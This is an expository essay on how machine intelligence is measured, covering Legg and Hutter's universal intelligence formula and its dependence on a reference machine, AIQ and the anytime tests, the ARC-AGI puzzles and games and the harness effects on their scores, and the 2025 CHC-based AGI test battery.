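Specialized systems score poorly on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a high reward in one fairly complex environment, which has a tiny weight, and little reward elsewhere. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Legg and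 Hutter did not know how people would score, and wondered whether they would do much better than some learning algorithms.

### How the choice of language changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In the theory, a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, sets the language. K has no value until someone chooses this machine, and the choice can determine which of two agents gets the higher intelligence score.

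Suppose there are only three environments. "Buttons" rewards an agent for pressing a different button from last time. "Coins" is the guessing game with fair coins. In "Slide", resting at the bottom of a playground slide gives a small immediate reward, while climbing gives nothing until the next turn, when sliding down gives a much larger reward. Agent A spots short patterns quickly but does not plan. Agent B plans ahead but is slow to spot patterns.

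| Environment | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | Complexity and weight on machine 1 | Complexity and weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 bit, 1/2 | 3 bits, 1/8 |
| Coins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 2 bits, 1/4 |
| Slide | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 1 bit, 1/2 |

On machine 1, agent A scores (0.9 × 1/2) + (0.5 × 1/4) + (0.2 × 1/8) = 0.60, and agent B scores 0.15 + 0.125 + 0.10 = 0.375. On machine 2, A falls to about 0.34 and B rises to about 0.56. The agents behave exactly as before, but their ranking reverses because slides happen to have shorter descriptions than buttons in machine 2's language.

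The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is a theorem that limits how much the choice of machine matters. Any of these machines can imitate any other by running a translator program, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any description. A few extra bits hardly matter in the complexity of a very long string. But Legg and Hutter's formula uses complexity as an exponent, so two bits changed the weights in the example by a factor of four, and ten bits would change them by a factor of about 1,000.

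Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change agents' relative scores. They had no rule for picking the machine, but they suggested using only simple ones and expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They also found that the order of their simplest example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

### What Leike and Hutter proved

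In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how serious the problem is. They describe an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, and the other leads to "hell", with no reward ever. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight and all the others together 0.1%. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, whatever either does afterwards. Reducing the other environments' weights this much is equivalent to adding only about ten bits to each of their programs.

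Using constructions of this kind, Leike and Hutter proved three results:

- AIXI scores highest only if its own reference machine matches the one used for scoring. With a badly chosen machine inside it, AIXI can come as close as one likes to the lowest possible score.
- For any fixed version of AIXI, some scoring machine gives it almost zero while other agents can score almost 1.
- For any agent that a computer can run, some scoring machine puts it within any chosen margin of the top score. Even an agent that does nothing can be almost the most intelligent.

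They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a reference machine.

These worst-case results prove that absurd rankings are possible, but an ordinary programming language might still give sensible ones. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can imitate each other, but found that the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but this leaves open the choice of standard. Legg and Hutter had criticised human intelligence tests because the results depend on how much weight the designers give to logic, language or visual puzzles. Their own formula requires a similar decision, which is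 less visible because it is made by choosing a programming language.

### Other objections and Legg and Hutter's replies

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every input, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no finite set of checks can establish that. If mathematicians instead defined it as a sequence that passes a particular set of checks, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the definition, but each practical test still needs its own evidence that it approximates the definition well. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time.

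A second objection is that a few very simple environments dominate the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that about 16 environments with a complexity of four bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for every harder problem, including any resembling science or business. A brilliant agent that was careless with simple problems would therefore score badly. Many of the simplest environments also give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they cannot distinguish between agents.

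Bill Hibbard proposed excluding every environment below some minimum complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that nobody knows where to set the minimum, and that the test would then be useless for weak agents. High complexity also does not guarantee difficulty. An environment may contain an intricate puzzle that agents can reach only through one long sequence of actions, so nearly every agent sees just the easy part. Legg and Hutter had recognised that complexity and difficulty differ, and gave the example of an intricate world that always gives the maximum reward. They weighted by complexity anyway because they wanted to favour agents that use Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

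The formula also requires every environment to supply a reward, which the physical world does not do. Legg and Hutter agree that reward is an interpretation of the world, such as the pain a person feels on touching something hot. But if they put the reward inside the agent, a perfect agent could always give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They say that a more accurate scheme would have a separate goal system between the agent and the world, and that they included it in the environment for convenience. They answer the objection that something might be intelligent without pursuing any goal by saying that nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. That answer is reasonable for a measure of usefulness, but testers may still give a low score to a capable system that does not treat the reward signal as its goal.

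Block's objection to the Turing test applies here too, because the formula depends only on behaviour. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of answers, as long as it works in enough environments. Leike and Hutter later proved that a long enough finite table of AIXI's first moves can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Legg and Hutter also leave the amount of computation an agent uses out of their definition, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. François Chollet's rival definition instead centres on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

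### Two attempts at a practical test

Hernández-Orallo had already built a simpler test, the C-test, in the late 1990s. It used letter series such as a, d, g, j (the next letter is m), with difficulty graded by a computable version of complexity. People's scores correlated highly with their results on a conventional IQ test. A 2003 study showed that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that such series tested at most part of intelligence.

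Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test of 2010 was meant to work for people, animals and machines, at any speed and level of ability. The examiner could stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, and more time would improve that estimate. To make the test feasible, they replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that includes response time, limited the number of turns, and adapted the difficulty to the agent being tested.

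They also required that the agent always be able to affect its future reward. Ordinary draughts fails this requirement because a player can reach a position where every move loses. A scoring rule that gave credit for losing slowly would fix this. The requirement also excludes Leike and Hutter's heaven and hell environment, where no action after the first affects the reward. It would not exclude a version in which later actions changed the reward by a trivial amount, unless the testers also set a minimum effect, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention as an option.

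Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the original formula with a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generated environments by writing random programs in BF, a programming language with eight commands, and added a ninth command for random numbers. Each extra bit makes a program half as likely to be generated, so simple environments appear more often without anyone having to calculate their complexity. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They ran each remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

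They tested AIQ on six kinds of agent, using 10,000 sampled programs for all but the slowest. With 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents ranked in the expected order, from random choice through several simple learning methods to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. With fewer turns, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learned slowly. Small changes to the language, such as a different number of symbols, did not alter the ranking.

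This evidence is encouraging but limited. Legg and Veness call the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure, and they tried only one machine, BF. They took comfort in the fact that BF was their first choice and that they had not searched for a machine that gave good results. All the agents were programs, most of them designed to learn from rewards, and the main check was whether the scores matched the researchers' expectations. AIQ may rank such programs well but be unable to compare them with anything else.

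### People against Q-learning

The comparison with people came from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's project. In a Spanish-language master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) states that the difference between people's scores and a program's on the test had to match the real difference expected in their intelligence.

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) used a simplified version of the anytime test that did not adapt to the agent or take speed into account. It compared 20 people aged 20 to 50 from a university department, including PhD students, researchers and teachers, with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. Each person did the same seven exercises as Q-learning.

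In each exercise, the player moved around a network of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, each repeated a fixed sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones, but players had to work out which character was which. The exercises lasted from 20 turns for three cells to 80 for nine. The full set of 350 turns took a person roughly 20 minutes.

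People saw the cells as coloured squares and clicked on the one they wanted to enter. The characters were abstract symbols, because something like a skull and crossbones would have helped people identify Evil. A green upward arrow marked a positive reward and a red downward arrow a negative one. Q-learning received a description of the cells' contents.

On a scale from −1 to 1, where a random player would average 0, people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). Both did worse as the exercises became more complex, with correlations of −0.257 for people and −0.444 for Q-learning.

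The test gave fairly sensible results within each group, since harder exercises produced lower scores, but it failed to compare the two groups properly. The people in the study could do research, teach and learn an unfamiliar subject, while Q-learning could do none of these, so a measure of general intelligence should have put them far apart. The scores probably reflected skill at exploiting short repeated patterns, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, who did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, concluded that the test was not general enough.

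The sample was small, so the study may have missed a real difference. But a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that people's true average was probably no more than about 0.05 higher than Q-learning's, so a gap as large as expected is unlikely.

The conditions also favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, each in 1,000 practice sessions, and kept the best. The people had no such preparation, and they could not wipe their memories between exercises. This may explain why they did not win, but the test is still flawed. If that much tuning can bring a simple algorithm up to a researcher's score, the score depends heavily on preparation for one kind of exercise.

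Legg and Veness suspected instead that the result arose because the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. They also objected that the test differed greatly from the universal measure. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had not used a full programming language to generate their environments, so the experiment is stronger evidence against their prototype than against the 2007 formula. However, the formula gives most of its weight to simple environments too, and Legg and Veness did not test people on AIQ, so they did not show that a more faithful version would do better.

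A defender of the measure could accept the result and say that people are no better than Q-learning at achieving goals across all computable environments. Legg and Hutter raised a similar possibility in 2007. This position is consistent, but it weakens their case for calling the quantity "intelligence". They argued that it captured what psychologists and ordinary people mean by the word, and hardly anyone means something that Q-learning and a university researcher have in equal amounts.

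### What later work changed

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blamed the way the test selected environments. Favouring short programs produced simple patterns and left little room for rich interaction, and each exercise started from scratch, so people could not build on what they knew. They called for environments with more social interaction and more gradual learning. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo followed up in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) by putting learning programs of different abilities together in cooperative and competitive settings to find out how to test social intelligence.

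*On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) separates two questions that the experiment had combined: whether a test is universal and whether it measures intelligence. A test is universal if every subject gets exactly the same task through an interface suited to that subject, with squares and arrows for people and symbols for a program. On this view, the prototype may well have been universal, but it "does not measure intelligence properly".

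The general idea remains influential. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes the anytime test in its review of proposed measures, but notes that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, cite Legg and Hutter's informal definition and agree that breadth of performance is what matters. But they reject a single average, because a system that fails only on trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only on the hardest. They instead plot success against difficulty and count a system as more general if its successes are concentrated among easier tasks, with a clean drop as tasks get harder.

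That would reveal erratic performance that a single average might hide. But their formula would oddly rate a system that solved everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder as more general than one that solved everything up to difficulty 10, because the first system's successes cover a narrower range of difficulty. Testers would therefore have to report ability alongside generality. They would also still have to decide which tasks to include and how to rank their difficulty, much as Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference machine.

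## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published a set of visual puzzles to test how well a system handles problems it has never seen. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and it is now known as ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation he co-founded in 2024, released harder puzzles as ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and simple video games as ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. AI systems did badly on each version at first. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three versions. Critics mostly dispute what these scores mean, because the tests have always measured something simpler than intelligence as Chollet defined it.

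### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with enough training data can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task. One of his examples was OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, which practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat the world champions, but ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

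Legg and Hutter's formula adds up rewards and ignores how the agent came to earn them. Chollet's formula divides by what the system started with and what it was taught. It also has weights for the value of each task and for the different ways of learning it, but the core of it is:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the training. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs 0.2 units of experience, it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. If the second needs 1.1 units, it scores 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5.

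Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because Chollet defined them with the same kind of uncomputable complexity that Legg and Hutter used. ARC-AGI-1 scored only the share of puzzles solved, and Chollet tried to control the other quantities through the design. The puzzles rely only on "core knowledge" that people acquire very early, such as the idea that objects persist, and each one has its own rule and just a few examples. But the score doesn't account for training, so a system that had practised on a million similar puzzles would get the same credit for each puzzle it solved as one that had seen none.

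Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that the test did not quantify generalisation. He also wrote that nobody had yet established its validity, meaning its ability to predict performance on other tasks.

### What one puzzle demands

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, followed by a test input. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the missing output. People see the grids as coloured squares, while language models usually get them as digits. In this made-up example, 0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow.

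```
Example 1        Example 2        Test
in      out      in      out      in

00000   00000    33330   33330    03330
03330   03330    30030   34430    03030
03030   03430    33330   33330    03330
03330   03330    00000   00000    00000
00000   00000    00000   00000    03030
                                  03030
                                  03330
```

The intended rule is to paint yellow any black area that green completely encloses. In the test grid, only the black cell in the second row qualifies, because the lower shape is open at the top. Getting this right takes at least four abilities:

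- **Reading the format.** The model receives the rows one after another, so cells that touch vertically in the picture are separated in the text.
- **Seeing objects.** The solver has to group the digits into a closed ring and an open U.
- **Inferring the rule.** This is the ability the test is meant to measure.
- **Drawing the output.** All 35 cells must be right, and one slip earns no credit.

A solver can also succeed with the wrong rule. The rule "Paint any black cell that has green somewhere to its left and right in the same row" fits both examples but fails on the test grid, where it would also paint two cells inside the U. If the test grid had contained only closed shapes, this rule would have produced the correct answer.

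### Perception errors and unintended rules

Xu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, gave GPT-4 text versions of 50 of the simpler puzzles, and it solved 13. When they instead gave it descriptions of the objects in each grid, which a separate program had identified, it solved nearly twice as many. Much of the original failure therefore came from GPT-4's difficulty in identifying objects from digits, although a list of objects also hints at which features matter to the rule.

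*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) separated the two steps more strictly, using image puzzles similar to ARC. A model first described each image in words without seeing the others, so it could not start looking for the rule. A model then tried to solve the puzzle from the descriptions alone. This beat the usual method of showing a model all the images together. The researchers read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of the failures to misperceived images.

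Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute examined correct answers as well as wrong ones. In 2023 it released ConceptARC, which has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. A solver that has grasped a concept should solve all ten. People solved about 91% of the puzzles, while GPT-4 solved 33% even with an improved prompt. A version of GPT-4 that could see images did worse when the puzzles were shown as pictures than the text-only version did when they were written as digits.

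Beger and colleagues (2025), also in Mitchell's group, tested newer models on ConceptARC in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* They asked each model to state its rule as well as produce the grid, and judged whether the rule captured the intended concept. With text, OpenAI's o3 matched human accuracy, solving roughly three quarters of the tasks. But roughly a quarter of its rules fitted the examples without capturing the concept, compared with under a tenth of people's. With images, accuracy dropped sharply, but the models still stated many correct rules that they failed to apply. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts in text and understated it in images.

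These findings depend on models reporting their rules faithfully, but a model may produce a grid by one method and describe another. The perception results also come from older models. The best current systems score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so they clearly have little trouble reading the grids. The finding about unintended rules is harder to dismiss, because a model could score highly while using such rules.

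### How well people do

The earliest human baseline for the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 came from two people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its 2025 competition, gives their scores as 97% and 98%. A 2021 New York University study tested a broader group on 40 of the puzzles, and participants solved 84% on average.

In *H-ARC*, a later and much larger study from the same laboratory, LeGris and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people online and covered all 800 public puzzles, allowing three attempts at each. Participants solved an average of 76.2% of the 400 training puzzles and 64.2% of the 400 harder evaluation puzzles. For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution. Nearly every puzzle is therefore within human ability, but the average participant failed about a third of the harder set. A claim that a machine has reached "human level" could mean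 that it matches the two early testers or that it matches the average online participant, and their scores differ by more than 30 percentage points.

### Brute force, o3 and ARC-AGI-2

The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a brute-force program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. ARC Prize later found that the 2020 entries had together solved 49% of the private set. A puzzle that can be solved by brute force provides little evidence about learning.

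Language models did even worse until late 2024. Scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). Then o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when OpenAI used 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance. The result also illustrated the problem he had described in 2019, because OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles and the higher score took far more computation. The 75.7% score was above the H-ARC average for the public evaluation puzzles and well below the scores of the two original testers, although o3 was tested on a different set of puzzles.

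ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but used rules with several interacting steps, which brute-force search handles poorly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report on the third version, says people spend about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 on one from the first version. More than 400 members of the public helped calibrate the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which answered the complaint about a baseline of two people but produced two human scores that are easy to confuse. At least two people solved each puzzle, so ARC Prize can say humans can solve 100% of them. The average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

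The second version did not stop models from practising for the test. ARC Prize kept the test puzzles private so that models could not memorise them. But a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, until it has practised on something close to almost any puzzle the testers might set. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the foundation believes this has happened with leading models, deliberately or not. It cites as evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only digits and no mention of colours, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which are the colours ARC uses. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much of its score came from that.

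Scores still rose quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's competition, where systems run offline on limited hardware, went from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting and use what it learns in later, harder levels.

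Several design choices respond to earlier criticisms. The designers rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries, apart from some easy opening levels. Only 25 of the games are public, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The designers also made the private games different from the public ones. Most importantly, the score now includes a measure of efficiency.

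That measure compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* divides the human number by the AI's number and squares the result, so taking twice as many actions earns 25%. A system that beats the baseline can earn at most 115% for a level. Later levels carry more weight, and a system cannot get full marks for a game unless it finishes every level. Here is an invented game with five levels:

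| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not finished | 0% |

The game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15, or 36.7%. The AI finished four of the five levels but scored only 0.25 on two of them. The total score is the average over all games.

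As with any average, different performances can produce the same score. A system would score 40% if it matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck because it had failed to learn something. A system that learned everything, but rather slowly, would also score 40% if it finished the whole game using about 58% more actions than people throughout.

The score is closer to Chollet's definition than plain accuracy is, but it counts only experience gained inside the game, not training before the test or computation during it. ARC Prize keeps systems built specially for the games off its official leaderboard, but leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much a general model has trained on similar games.

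Counting actions does not prove that a model understood a game as people do, either. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that two players can be equally efficient without having learned the same abstractions. The ConceptARC results raised much the same concern about correct grids.

### What "human level" means in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the foundation's technical report gives 486 across all the games considered. Each person had a 90-minute session with one attempt at each game, and received about $130 plus $5 for every game solved. Usually ten or more people tried a game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished it.

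When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. ARC Prize soon changed it to the median player on each level, because one lucky run could set an unfair standard. The median excludes players who gave up before completing the level.

That exclusion makes a large difference. In ARC Prize's published records for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (about 42%) solved the game. All ten players who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but its estimate is consistent with the solving rate.

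momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measures to get the result it wanted. The accusation goes too far, since ARC Prize published its rules and much of its data. But the 100% for humans is true by definition, while the AI figure is a measurement, and putting them side by side invites readers to think that ordinary people get everything right. The choice of baseline doesn't explain why the first models did so badly, though. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led at launch with 0.5%, and moving to the median added only about half a point to scores.

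### Astra's two scores

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, depending on the harness.

On each turn, a model receives the current state of the game, reasons privately, and replies with an action. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can keep notes that it writes in its visible replies, but it loses its private reasoning after every action. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning from one request to the next. When the record gets too long, it compresses the earlier material using a feature that OpenAI designed for its models.

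OpenAI had complained about this in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol was doing poorly. Without its past reasoning, the model had to work out the game again on every turn. The official harness at the time also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the record, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

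The two headline scores for Astra also come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the full set:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
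| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the adapter and the standard harness is 36 points when both use the "max" setting and 45 when both use "high". The amount of reasoning hardly affects the score with the adapter but affects it a great deal with the standard harness, where the model oddly does better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

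The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher figure. But keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games. People remember why they made their last move without being told to write it down, so discarding the model's reasoning imposes an auxiliary demand that the human testers did not face. The adapter also cannot produce the higher score by itself. OpenAI used the same two features with GPT-5.6 Sol and got 38.3%, although on different games.

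ARC Prize defends the standard harness as providing common conditions for comparing models, and says that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. That is a reasonable requirement for a model that must work through a minimal interface, but failing to meet it doesn't show that the model can't learn the games. With the adapter, however, outsiders cannot read the preserved reasoning or see exactly how OpenAI's software compresses it, so they cannot fully separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software.

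Other harnesses supply much more of the model's strategy. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a computer program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 95.35% on the public games, seven times its official score. If a game scored below 80, they reran it with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raised the total somewhat. But most of the improvement probably came from the human-designed strategy, much as the persona prompt helped GPT-4.5 in the Turing test.

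ARC Prize had warned about this in its technical report. A harness that researchers had built using a few of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize took this as clear evidence that reading the grids was not what held models back. That conclusion is too strong, because the harness let the model use code to search and transform its record of the game. The result shows that the right tools can overcome a problem with reading the grids, but not how much trouble a model has reading them without those tools.

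ARC Prize said in its April report that its official leaderboard would use no harness. But any test of this kind needs software to pass the game to the model and control what it remembers. The foundation now reports results from both the standard harness and the adapter. A score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore describes a model in a particular set-up, and changing the set-up can change how models rank. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, while the foundation's results page lists Fable at 97.7%. In its frameworks, Google DeepMind also tries to answer whether a test of AGI should assess a model alone or a whole system.

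### After the scores reached 100%

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more trial and error than people, even on games the systems could finish. With the adapter and the "max" setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The foundation accepted that, by its own measure of efficiency, Astra had surpassed people. It also repeated that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It pointed out that the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

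This position is consistent if a low score on ARC-AGI-3 rules out AGI but a high score doesn't establish it. ARC Prize treated low scores this way when it published its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." But a low score can rule out AGI only if it reflects a lack of ability, and GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was low partly because the software kept discarding its reasoning. Earlier models did fail, since even GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the better settings, but the failure was smaller than the published number suggested.

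There is also still little evidence about what ARC scores predict, a gap Chollet identified in 2019. Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on the first two versions with LMArena, a ranking based on which answers users prefer, and found that models with higher ARC scores did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena. Users' preferences are a poor standard for intelligence, since people may prefer an answer because it is friendly. A more useful study would test whether ARC-AGI-3 scores predict how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar job.

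ARC Prize also relies on comparing public and private games to detect overfitting, but it has given conflicting accounts of which are harder. In its April report, it described the private games as significantly more difficult. Its current testing policy says the public games are harder than the ones it uses for commercial models. Outside researchers cannot check these accounts because the foundation does not release the private games for general academic use, as *Schema* (2026), the paper on Zeng and colleagues' harness, notes.

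Open systems still trail the leading commercial models on ARC-AGI-3, but they now score well above the results that made headlines in the spring. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for a system that ran without internet access on a single graphics processor. The system kept files of confirmed and rejected rules as it played, which gave it the kind of lasting memory that models must provide for themselves under the standard harness. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

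## The 2025 "Definition of AGI" test battery

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues (2025), defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each one. Whereas ARC-AGI tests one kind of ability in depth, this paper uses a broad battery of tests covering ten abilities taken from psychology. Each ability is worth 10% of an "AGI Score". GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

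The authors include Gary Marcus, who had criticized the evidence in "Sparks of AGI", and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the battery. Their test is much more explicit than its predecessors about which abilities it covers and how much each one counts. But many of its tasks measure several abilities at once, the authors report no trial of the whole battery on people, and the total depends heavily on how one averages the scores.

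### The theory behind the ten abilities

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns in test scores. For example, if people who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on a history test, but are only slightly better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, the vocabulary and history tests probably depend on a shared ability that hardly affects scores on the rotation test.

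Psychologists have been doing this for over a century, and CHC theory arranges the results in a hierarchy. The bottom level has dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of unrelated items. The middle level has broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The top level is a general factor, included because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Nearly all major individually administered intelligence tests now follow the theory to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but they also refer readers to psychologists who dispute parts of it.

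CHC theory is based on factor analysis of people's test scores, so it describes how people differ from one another. Factor analysis would not find an ability that every adult had to the same degree. Intelligence tests for adults rarely check whether someone knows that a glass bottle will break on concrete, but a machine might not know this. Hendrycks and colleagues partly fixed this problem by adding tests of common sense, spotting physically impossible events in videos, and avoiding made-up facts. These additions are sensible, but the evidence for CHC theory gives them little support. The researchers left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind and not the body.

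Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally and take no position on which matter most. In people, reasoning tests are good predictors of performance on other cognitive tests, which would be a reason to give reasoning more weight, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this correlation may not hold in AI systems. The same doubt applies to the CHC categories on which the rest of the design depends, because psychologists derived them from correlations of the same kind.

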